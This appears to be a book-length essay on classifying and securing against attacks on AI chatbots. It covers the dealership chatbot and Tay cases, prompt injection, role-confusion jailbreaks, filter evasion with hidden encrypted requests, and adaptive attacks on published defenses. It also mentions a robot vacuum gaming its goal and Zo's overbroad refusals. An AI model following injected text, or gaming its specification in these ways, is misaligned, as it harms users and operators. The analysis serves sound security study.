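The main problem with the definition is the word "permits", which can mean "doesn't forbid", as when the law permits a tax loophole, or only "fails to stop", as when a program permits a break-in. Schneier's examples include insider trading and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which engineers programmed cars to recognise a test and behave differently. The law forbade both, so "permits" can only mean "fails to stop" there. The formal definition in his essay *The Coming AI Hackers* (2023) covers an exploitation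 that "subverts the rules or norms" of a system, which again includes both cases. Neither definition therefore separates direct hacking, which breaks a rule, from gaming, which uses a gap in one.

The word "unanticipated" in Schneier's definition is also a problem. AI developers expect jailbreaks, and only the particular wording surprises them. Much misuse is expected too. The maker of a translation program knows that swindlers will use it to translate letters to their victims, so this is not a hack by Schneier's definition, although the maker may still want to do something about it. Schneier himself calls the term subjective. His definition is useful for noticing attackers in unexpected places, but less useful for deciding what to do about them.

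### Testing the definitions

Suppose a program reserves space for a name of up to 50 letters and never checks the length. An attacker enters a longer name, and the extra letters overwrite whatever the program stores next, perhaps a record of which users are administrators. Almost everyone would call this kind of memory corruption hacking, even though the processor carried out every instruction exactly as its manual describes. If the code were the specification, no program could depart from its specification, and direct hacking would be impossible. The specification therefore has to describe Dullien's intended machine, on which entering a long name never makes a visitor an administrator.

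Card counting falls on the other side. A blackjack player who counts cards keeps track of what the dealer has dealt and bets more when the remaining cards favour the player. The rules of blackjack don't forbid remembering cards or changing one's bet. The casino offers the game in order to win on average, though, and a skilled counter can reverse that, so card counting is gaming. Casinos responded by using more decks, shuffling earlier and asking counters to leave. Nevada has also banned devices that help players count. A player there with a computer hidden in his shoe breaks a rule, while a player who does the same sums in her head doesn't. (Computer scientists study a similar problem as strategic classification, in which people adjust what a scoring program sees in order to get a better score.)

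The dealer's chatbot is harder to classify. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), a software engineer called Chris White was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, in California, when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. To see how general it was, he asked it to write some computer code, and it did. His screenshots spread, and other people tried the chatbot, which was open to anyone. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to a sale in two messages. In the first he told it how to answer customers, and in the second he said he wanted a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, for at most a dollar. According to GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023), the bot called it a deal and "a legally binding offer", although it wasn't binding.

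Aharon Horwitz, who runs Fullpath, the company that made the chatbot, drew a distinction very close to the one between gaming and hacking. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) wrote that people had "gamed it", but that hundreds of attempts to hack it had all failed and "the system performed exactly as designed". He separately counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and said 99% of them failed, which means about 30 worked. In a statement printed by The Autopian, the company described "3000+ attempts to hack the chat" and said the chatbot had blocked every one. These appear to be the same 3,000 attempts. If so, the company described them all as hacking attempts and counted about 30 successes as failures.

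Whether Horwitz was right depends on what Fullpath had told the model to do. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and found that the bot often refused silly requests and kept to the subject of cars, so it evidently had a limit on topics. White's request for computer code was harmless, but it broke that limit, which makes it a minor case of direct hacking. Bakke's request was about a Tahoe, so it stayed on topic. If the instructions did not cover prices or taking orders from customers, he kept within the rules and got an outcome that no dealer wants, which is gaming. The same two messages would have been a hack if the dealer had written "never agree to a price" in the instructions.

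A jailbreak can also look like ordinary use, since the attacker only types. It is direct hacking whenever the developer has specified what the model must refuse. For example, a model whose rules forbid revealing the endings of detective novels violates its specification when it names the murderer. This is true even though the model computed its answer from its training in the usual way, just as the processor in the memory example worked in the usual way. The two cases differ because a programmer can describe the intended machine for a small program in a page or two, but nobody can do this for a chatbot.

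### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous example of users turning an AI system against its makers, and people still disagree about whether those users hacked, gamed or misused it.

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and two messaging services. It was an experiment in "conversational understanding" and imitated the slang of a teenage American girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers gave Tay a basic grasp of language by training it on anonymized public data and material written by professional comedians. Once online, it was supposed to find patterns in its conversations and use them in later ones. Microsoft's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready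 Yet* (2016) reported. Tay had some protections, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan, an anonymous forum with many trolls, started a thread about Tay at 11:00. For almost six hours they provoked it more or less at random, which got some laughs but in Thomas's view did not poison it. At about 16:50 someone stumbled on an unannounced function that made Tay repeat whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". By 16:55 another user had posted instructions on 4chan.

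After that, anyone with an account could make Tay post anything. Within 16 hours of its launch it had sent about 96,000 tweets, or 100 a minute, and many of them were racist, antisemitic or abusive. Microsoft took it offline and began deleting the worst tweets. A week later Tay came back online by accident and got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" to its more than 200,000 followers several times a second, according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft took it offline again, though nobody seems to have attacked it that time.

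Microsoft's account of what had happened with Tay changed within a day. On March 24 a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds like misuse of an ability that worked. On March 25 Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a post by Peter Lee, its head of research. Lee described a coordinated attack by people who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", which sounds like hacking. He said Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested the bot but had made a critical oversight for this specific attack, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

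The best argument that Tay was hacked comes from Thomas and the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictation. Trolls cropped their screenshots so that Tay seemed to be speaking for itself. He calls the "repeat after me" function a backdoor and compares it to a shop's payment terminal that still accepts the manufacturer's test cards. Thomas guessed that the function was left over from development, and in a follow-up post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to rules in an older open-source chatbot library. If they are right, Microsoft did not intend to release Tay with this function, and the trolls made it do something outside its specification.

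This is plausible, but Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong. He first wrote that Tay learned the dictated phrases and repeated them later, but withdrew this claim the same day because he could find no evidence for it. If an engineer had added the function deliberately, as a bit of fun for teenagers, then it worked as intended when Tay repeated what users told it to, and those users were gaming the system.

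The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copied from what users dictated, but that some odd ones came unprompted. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay brought up Hitler. IEEE Spectrum took this as language Tay had picked up from the trolls, which would mean Tay was used as built, since the point of the experiment was for it to pick up language from users. Thomas thought it looked like the ordinary nonsense of a program that builds sentences from a large body of text without understanding them, in which case nobody exploited anything in that exchange and Tay was just not very good.

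It is therefore too simple to say that Tay was hacked. Gaming is the safest description of the dictated tweets, because it doesn't require guessing what the engineers meant to remove before the launch. It also fits any tweets in which Tay reproduced what trolls had taught it, since the trolls ruined the experiment while following its rules. Misuse fits a smaller part of what happened. New America reports that Tay harassed public figures, including the game developer Zoë Quinn. Tay was built to talk to people on Twitter, so anyone who used it to send abuse to Quinn was using a working ability to hurt her.

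The software ethics researchers Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) thought Microsoft should have expected trouble whatever the mechanism. They argued in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that software that learns from the public "always has this sort of vulnerability". Developers normally test a program against a specification and then release code that stays fixed, so they can trace an error to a piece of the code. A program that keeps changing as it learns has no final version to test. Miller and colleagues would have had people monitor Tay closely enough during its first day that the public never saw an offensive tweet. At 100 tweets a minute and three seconds a tweet, five people reading at any one time could have checked everything Tay said.

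### When the specification is vague

It is hard to decide whether Tay left its specification, partly because Microsoft's phrase for what Tay should have, "casual and playful conversation", rules out so little. Modern chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a developer tells a model only to be helpful and harmless. A user asks for a truthful but harsh review of a small restaurant, then keeps asking for harsher versions, and after five rounds has a cruel one. The model helped the user at every step, but it may have harmed the owner. Two reasonable people could read the transcript and disagree about whether the model violated its specification, and no fact about the model would settle the disagreement.

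Whether a model left its specification is a separate question from whether its developers wanted the outcome. A specification is useful only if people can apply it before they know the outcome, so developers who look at the review and say "we never wanted that" haven't shown that the model violated it. If every outcome they disliked counted as a violation, gaming would disappear as a category, and the developers could never discover that their own rules were at fault.

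Making a rulebook longer helps up to a point. OpenAI's, for example, covers the related case of a user who asks for a roast. But no rulebook will cover everything. Schneier writes in *When AIs Start Hacking* that goals are "always underspecified in human language and thought". He was writing about machines that exploit the wording of their own goals, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things but learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the back. A person who looks for gaps in a chatbot's rules benefits from the same incompleteness.

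The vagueness affects some cases more than others. A model that gives someone instructions for a bomb has broken its rules on any reading of them. Many requests fall between that case and the restaurant review, where "hack" and "gaming" are both defensible, and people with something at stake will choose the word that suits them.

### What follows from the label

The New York Times filed a copyright suit against OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and its complaint quoted passages that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", but did not accuse it of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The Times answered that it had simply used the product. It said it could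 get memorized stories out of the model by supplying the first few words or sentences of an article, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported. This method uses a language model's most basic function, which is to continue a given text.

OpenAI also said that it would fix the "bug", that the prompts violated its terms of use, and that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way", according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024). Horwitz had defended the dealer's chatbot in nearly the same words, saying that real shoppers don't behave like that. They don't, but attackers do, so this doesn't show that a system is secure. Calling the behaviour a bug is a much larger concession, because if ChatGPT was not supposed to reproduce articles, it failed to meet its specification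 and OpenAI was responsible for fixing the flaw, whoever found it. Perhaps the Times did "hack" ChatGPT but, like the locksmith, did nothing wrong.

The label also suggests a remedy. The builder can try to patch a flaw, since the specification already says what the system should have done, so it makes sense to pay outsiders to report flaws. In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute supported new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that pay for reports of ways around a model's safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* objects that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak and that developers grade reports by criteria they don't explain, and it asks developers to publish those criteria. Doing so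 would also reduce vagueness, since developers would have to write down part of the specification to say in advance which results count as serious.

Patching doesn't help when the system did what its rules say. If a passenger splits her refund claim, the airline's programmers will find no error in the code, because the mistake is in a rule that limits each refund instead of the total. Someone has to redesign the rule, as Formula 1's governing body did when it required cars to have exactly four wheels. The new rule may have gaps of its own. Changing laws can be very slow, and Schneier (2023), in *Everything Is Hackable*, worries about loopholes that take years to close or that politics makes impossible to close. Operators can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon.

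In misuse, the system works as intended, as it did for the smuggler's booking, so there is no flaw to patch or bad rule to rewrite. The airline can restrict who may book, watch for suspicious patterns, or stop selling the route, but each of these burdens honest passengers. Fullpath chose monitoring and added a feature that identifies and bans pranksters. This seems a reasonable way to deal with bored people on the internet, but it doesn't make the bot any less likely to accept a silly price from anyone the feature misses.

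Removing Tay's "repeat after me" feature would have stopped users from dictating its words, but the bot would still have learned from whoever talked to it. Microsoft restricted Tay's successor, Zo, which was active from 2016 to 2019. Zo shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects, and if a user kept pressing, it would leave with a line like "im better than u bye". This made it much harder to get Zo to insult a religion, but presumably also harder to get a polite answer to a harmless question about one, such as the date of Easter.

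## Why language models are harder to secure than ordinary software

Dullien could prove his password program secure because a few lines describe what it should do with any input. Nobody can write such a description for a chatbot, because people can type any text, and the right reply depends on what the text means, who sent it and what they want it for. Without a complete specification, nobody can prove that the model always does what it should. Language models also take in commands and data in the same form, a mistake that database programmers learned to avoid years ago. Several theorists have tried to prove that nobody can fully repair these weaknesses, but some of their theorems prove much less than the headlines suggest.

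### The missing specification

Language models are harder to secure than ordinary software because no short rule sorts prompts into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. A prompt of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models work with) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms, far too many to test. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers also has too many possible inputs to test, 2^128 pairs, but a programmer can prove it correct for all of them because one short rule gives the right answer every time.

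In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev considers the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". A historian, a cryptography student and a thief could all send it, and each would want a different answer. Vassilev accepts that no universal definition of good and bad information exists, and so takes as given whatever policy the company running the model has chosen. But people write policies in ordinary language too, so the policies are also ambiguous. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser saw a similar problem with the popular goal of aligning AI with human values, which she called "a moving target" in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025).

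Researchers who study image classifiers have a partial workaround for this problem. They take a photo that a classifier labels correctly and require the label to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. A computer can check this requirement, and nobody has to define what counts as a stop sign. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT class, that real attackers put stickers on stop signs, which easily exceeds any such limit. But the requirement can't cover every possible change, because if an attacker repainted the sign as a yield sign, the classifier would be right to change its label.

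Text doesn't offer even this much, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a version with every word changed can mean the same thing. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) treats a usable definition of "nearby" texts as an open problem. The researchers instead defined box-shaped mathematical regions to represent harmful behavior, and checked three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic language. All three passed some points inside the boxes as safe, however the researchers drew the boxes. Those points may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. How much the result means also depends on how well the boxes represent harm, and the researchers again needed a specification to define them.

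### Commands and data

Prompt injection is very much like SQL injection, a problem ordinary software once had. Many websites keep their records in databases and send them commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the airline's site lets staff look up a booking by surname. In an unsafe version, the program pastes whatever the person typed into the middle of an SQL command and sends the result to the database as one piece of text. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command and, at worst, read or alter the whole database.

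The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before it handles the surname, so it treats any SQL in the surname as part of the name to search for. Nothing an attacker types there can become a command, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security engineers not to count on a similar cure for prompt injection. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve him. A database would have kept the CV separate from its commands, but a language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run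 of text and predicts the next token from all of it, with no built-in distinction between instructions and information.

Engineers can partly address the problem by trying to detect injected instructions, training the model to prioritize real ones, or marking which parts of the text are data. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks the model resembles a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can cause to act on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends limiting the damage a confused model can do, and not using one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

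He writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had spent a decade building databases into their websites without protecting them, and he fears that companies are now doing the same with language models.

The comparison with databases understates the difficulty in one respect. A database can store a surname without acting on it, but the data a model reads often should affect what it does. A recruiter who uses a model to score CVs wants the score to depend on what each CV says. A user who asks an agent to buy the ingredients on a recipe page wants it to buy what the page lists. Even a model that separated commands from data perfectly would have to let the data influence its actions, so an applicant could still get a better score by lying about his experience.

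### Role confusion

Before text reaches the model, the provider's software puts markers around each part to show whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool. If models always followed these markers, they could provide much of the protection that a parameterised query gives against injected commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* and found that models judge who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds.

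To measure this, the researchers first took passages of ordinary web text and made five versions of each, with each version wrapped in the markers for one role: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its replies, or material from tools. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each version, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the markers from that activity. Since the versions were otherwise identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

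They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers and 85% when they put user markers around the entire conversation. Even with the user markers, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. The probe relied almost entirely on the passage's style rather than its label. In a larger test with 200 real conversations and four models, text in the style of a user scored 76–88% as user text even when its markers labeled it as a tool's output.

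The team tested whether this confusion could be exploited in six OpenAI models from 2025, using 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests, with or without standard jailbreaks. When the team added text that resembled a model's own reasoning, three of the models complied more than 80% of the time, and the three in the GPT-5 family 17–52% of the time. The attack required only a single message and no access to the models' weights.

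Two further tests suggest that style was the cause. Rewording the added text so that it kept its argument but no longer sounded like a model's reasoning cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Replacing plausible arguments with absurd ones made almost no difference (60% against 63%). The models apparently treated the arguments as conclusions they had already reached, without evaluating them.

The same measurement also helps predict whether ordinary prompt injection will succeed. In 1,000 trials, a web page contained an instruction for an agent to send out a private file. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the instruction least like a user's, and 70% of the time when it rated the instruction most like a user's.

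Ye and colleagues conclude that when a model resists an injection, it is usually because it has learned to recognize that kind of attack, not because it has identified where the text came from. This defense may fail against a new attack that doesn't resemble the old ones. A model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will also treat its own user's legitimate requests that way.

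The probes covered four models with 20 to 120 billion weights, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. Developers may also have since trained newer models to resist this attack. The researchers are more hopeful than David C. They treat role confusion as a failure of learning, and suggest using probes to check whether a new training method creates real boundaries. Better training could make a model much less likely to mistake a web page for its user, but the model would still separate commands from data less reliably than a parameterised query, which does so by construction.

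### How a prompt shifts the odds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can be exploited even if it behaves well nearly all the time, because attackers choose the text it has to continue and can choose text that makes a rare behavior common.

One theory treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a good one and a bad one, where the bad source has a small weight, α. The mixture is like a newspaper column that a kind writer and a spiteful writer publish under one name, with the spiteful one writing one column in a million. A reader who opens the paper can be almost certain that the kind writer wrote today's column. After several nasty sentences, she should change her mind and expect the rest to be nasty too. In this theory, a language model continues a text in the same way, so an attacker can make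 bad output more likely by writing bad opening sentences.

The mathematics is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on new evidence:

odds of the bad source after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt)

The last fraction is how many times more likely the bad source was to produce the prompt. Suppose that α is one in a million and that each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The odds start at 1 to 999,999 and become even after about 14 sentences, because ln 999,999 ≈ 13.8. The bad source has only 2% of the weight after 10 sentences, but 55% after 14 and 99.8% after 20.

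The number of sentences the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the probability of the bad behavior. If the developer reduces that probability from one in a million to one in a billion, the attacker needs 21 sentences instead of 14.

The general theorem works with scores. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and the bad source's average score never rises above some negative level γ. If each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β on average, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, with a length of

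(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences.

With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 20. Wolf and colleagues proved similar results for some common defenses. If the operator puts good instructions before the user's text, the prompt length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates n replies and picks the best, the attacker needs only ln(n)/β extra sentences, which is about seven for a thousand replies when β is 1. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

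The researchers also tried the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, Meta's 2023 model. Nobody knows how to extract a "bad source" from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. Prompts generated with the copy made the original disagreeable after about three sentences. They estimated that β was about five times larger in this model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training generally makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

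Any model's text can be described mathematically as a mixture of a good source and a bad one, so that assumption is weak. The stronger assumption is that the two sources stay distinguishable, with each further sentence shifting the odds toward the bad source by at least some fixed factor on average, however long the prompt already is. Training on many manipulative prompts followed by refusals might weaken this distinction, because the good source would also assign such prompts a higher probability, and each one would then shift the odds less. If the first sentence multiplied the odds by e and each later sentence had half the effect of the one before on the log-odds, even an endless prompt would multiply the odds by only e^2, or about seven.

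The theorem also covers only the model, without the classifiers or account bans around it, and guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad. That sentence may only be rude, so the theorem doesn't show that a model can be made to answer a dangerous technical question correctly.

### Weak filters and strong models

A developer can put a filter in front of a model to block bad prompts instead of changing the model itself. Such filters need to be fast and inexpensive to run, so they are usually much smaller than the models they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can in principle be exploited, because a strong model can find a message hidden in a text when a weak filter can't tell that the text contains one.

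Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large primes to get n, chooses a starting number, and asks for the result of squaring it many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. People who don't know the primes apparently have to do the squarings one after another, so using more computers at once doesn't help. The maker can use the primes to get the answer much faster.

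For example, with n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 1,024. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they also know that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 steps. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2^4, or 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits, and the maker can make the repeated squaring take as long as they like.

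The proof then goes as follows:

1. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. With some extra processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits to anyone without the time to solve the puzzle.
2. A text generator makes random choices as it writes. The attacker uses the digits in place of those choices to produce an innocent prompt, such as a request for a poem.
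3. The model works backwards from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from other innocent ones. It can block the attack only by blocking ordinary users as well.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the digits, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The filter must also be much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use that filter instead of the model.

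Step 3 requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles in requests for poems. Ball and colleagues built such a model, but no ordinary chatbot does this. Marinov and Fitzgerald, in notes from a class that Gluch taught, explain that the theorem shows no weak filter is safe for every possible model, not that attackers can jailbreak any particular model already in use. The result matters most to someone who has to guard a model they can't inspect and don't trust, such as a regulator or a customer of an unfamiliar developer.

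Ball and colleagues concede that the model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. People regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, though it doesn't show how often such flaws lead to thefts.

The final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) adds small experiments that test two public filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through and ShieldGemma 79%. Disguising the prompts so that reading them took some extra computation raised these figures to as much as 88% and 92%. This fits the theory, at least for these small filters. But both filters also missed many undisguised prompts, for reasons that have nothing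 to do with cryptography.

The theorem is weaker than Quanta Magazine's conclusion that, whatever walls developers build, "there's always going to be a way to break through". The first of three reasons is the size of the gap it requires between the filter's computing power and the model's. If the model can take t steps, the proof covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. For a model that takes a trillion steps, an ε of 0.5 would cover only filters limited to about a million. It would not cover a filter with a hundredth of the model's computing power, although an ε of 0.9 would.

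A second reason is that a developer can also check the model's answers. If the model replies to a disguised request with plain instructions for a bomb, an output filter can scan them. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, but it concerns harm that is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. The theorem holds even when the filter is stronger than the model.

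Finally, the theorem doesn't apply to filters that read a model's internal activity. The model has to decrypt the hidden request to answer it, and a monitor inside the model might detect the request at that point, though nobody has proved that it would. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires both access to a model's internals and computing power comparable to the model's own. Their theorem supports the first requirement better than the second, because it shows that very weak filters fail, but not that filters as powerful as the model succeed.

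### Gödel and the guardrails

In a 2026 paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt, for any kind of AI system, present or future. When the paper came out, NIST announced that there would "always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules". Vassilev's theorem doesn't prove this, though it may well be true of today's models.

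The theorem adapts a famous result by Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. Consider the statement "no program shorter than a million bits can print the text x". It is true of infinitely many texts, because there are only finitely many short programs and each prints at most one. Now suppose that a reliable checker could verify a proof of it for some text:

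1. Write a program that searches through all texts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then prints x.
2. This program is short. It has to contain the number one million, which takes 20 bits, and a fixed set of instructions for searching and checking, which might take some tens of thousands.
3. A program much shorter than a million bits has therefore printed x, so the statement was false, and the checker was not reliable after all.

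In Vassilev's version, x is a prompt that the company's policy forbids. A guardrail has to recognize that the prompt is forbidden, which doesn't require proving anything about the length of the programs that could print it. The proof doesn't show that even one forbidden prompt would go unrecognized. Its search program even goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which would require some way of identifying them.

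Vassilev's theorem can't imply that every guardrail lets some attack through, because it also applies to a guardrail that blocks every prompt. Such a guardrail would be useless, but no attack could get past it.

Vassilev gives a second proof for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, and the paper treats the checker's failure to prove it as confirming the theorem. Because the number of prompts is finite, a table with the right decision for each would be a perfect guardrail. Such a table would be far too large to build, and nobody knows all the right decisions, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out.

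*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more careful account of what such theorems imply. It shows that a guard that sees the prompt can perfectly enforce a policy if and only if some program could decide every case correctly. A ban on printing one particular credit card number meets this condition, but a ban on printing any program that would ever delete a file does not, for the same reason that no perfect virus detector exists. Nobody can tell whether a ban on helping thieves meets the condition until someone defines the ban precisely.

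Vassilev's practical advice is sound even without the theorem. Developers should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

### Existence and cost

A proof that a successful attack prompt exists is of little use to a defender without an estimate of how much effort it takes to find one. Impossibility theorems about AI defenses rarely include such an estimate. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), for example, proves that no defense wrapped around a model can eliminate all failures if it leaves useful prompts alone and its output changes only slightly when a prompt changes slightly. A filter that blocks some prompts outright and passes very similar ones may not meet the second condition. For defenses that meet both, the theorem establishes that some failures will remain, but not how many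 there are or how hard they are to find.

Wolf and colleagues come closer to measuring how hard an attack is, because they calculate how long the prompt must be. But a short prompt can still be hard to find. Their proof draws it from the bad source, which attackers can't reach directly. Their stand-in for that source was a further-trained version of a model whose weights Meta had published. Someone who can only send messages to a hosted chatbot would need another way to find the right sentences. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the attacker can produce harmful prompts with little computation, but only for a model that someone has built to decrypt them. The role confusion experiments did measure the effort needed to attack real models, and it was low, since one message was often enough.

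Vassilev told NIST that the aim should be to make new exploits take more resources than attackers have. This doesn't require perfect security, but he explained why it may still be hard to achieve. Finding and using an unknown flaw in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state, whereas people attack a language model by writing to it in ordinary language and can rephrase a request in practically unlimited ways.

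## What it costs to break guarded models

Developers need to know what resources an attack takes to judge whether attackers could break a model's safeguards, but many published tests don't measure this. They report how many attacks from a fixed list succeeded. A defense can block every attack on the list and still fail against someone who makes a few dozen attempts of their own.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defense

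Fred Cohen's defense against the virus that begins with 1234567 would have passed every test that used only that virus, but it would have failed against an adaptive attacker, who studies a defense and revises the attack until it works. Researchers often test defenses for language models on prompts that others have already published, and these tests have the same weakness. Sometimes the developers have even trained the defense on similar prompts.

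In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses. Most of the defenses' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against MetaSecAlign, a model with extra training against prompt injection, the success rate rose from the 2% its developers had reported to 96%. Data Sentinel checks for injected instructions by giving a second model a secret key to repeat, since an injected instruction should distract it from that task. Its developers had found that it missed almost nothing, but the new attack got past it every time.

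The table shows results for an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and did office and travel tasks. The attacker could plant text in material the agent would read. The fixed attack came with the test, while the adaptive attack was an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per task.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
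|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard blocked the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack still beat them in most cases. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The fixed attack was even more misleading as a test of GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. It never worked, even with no defense, while the adaptive attack worked 75% of the time. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would have seen no need for a defense.

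People did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run, but the best single contestant still succeeded in 75%.

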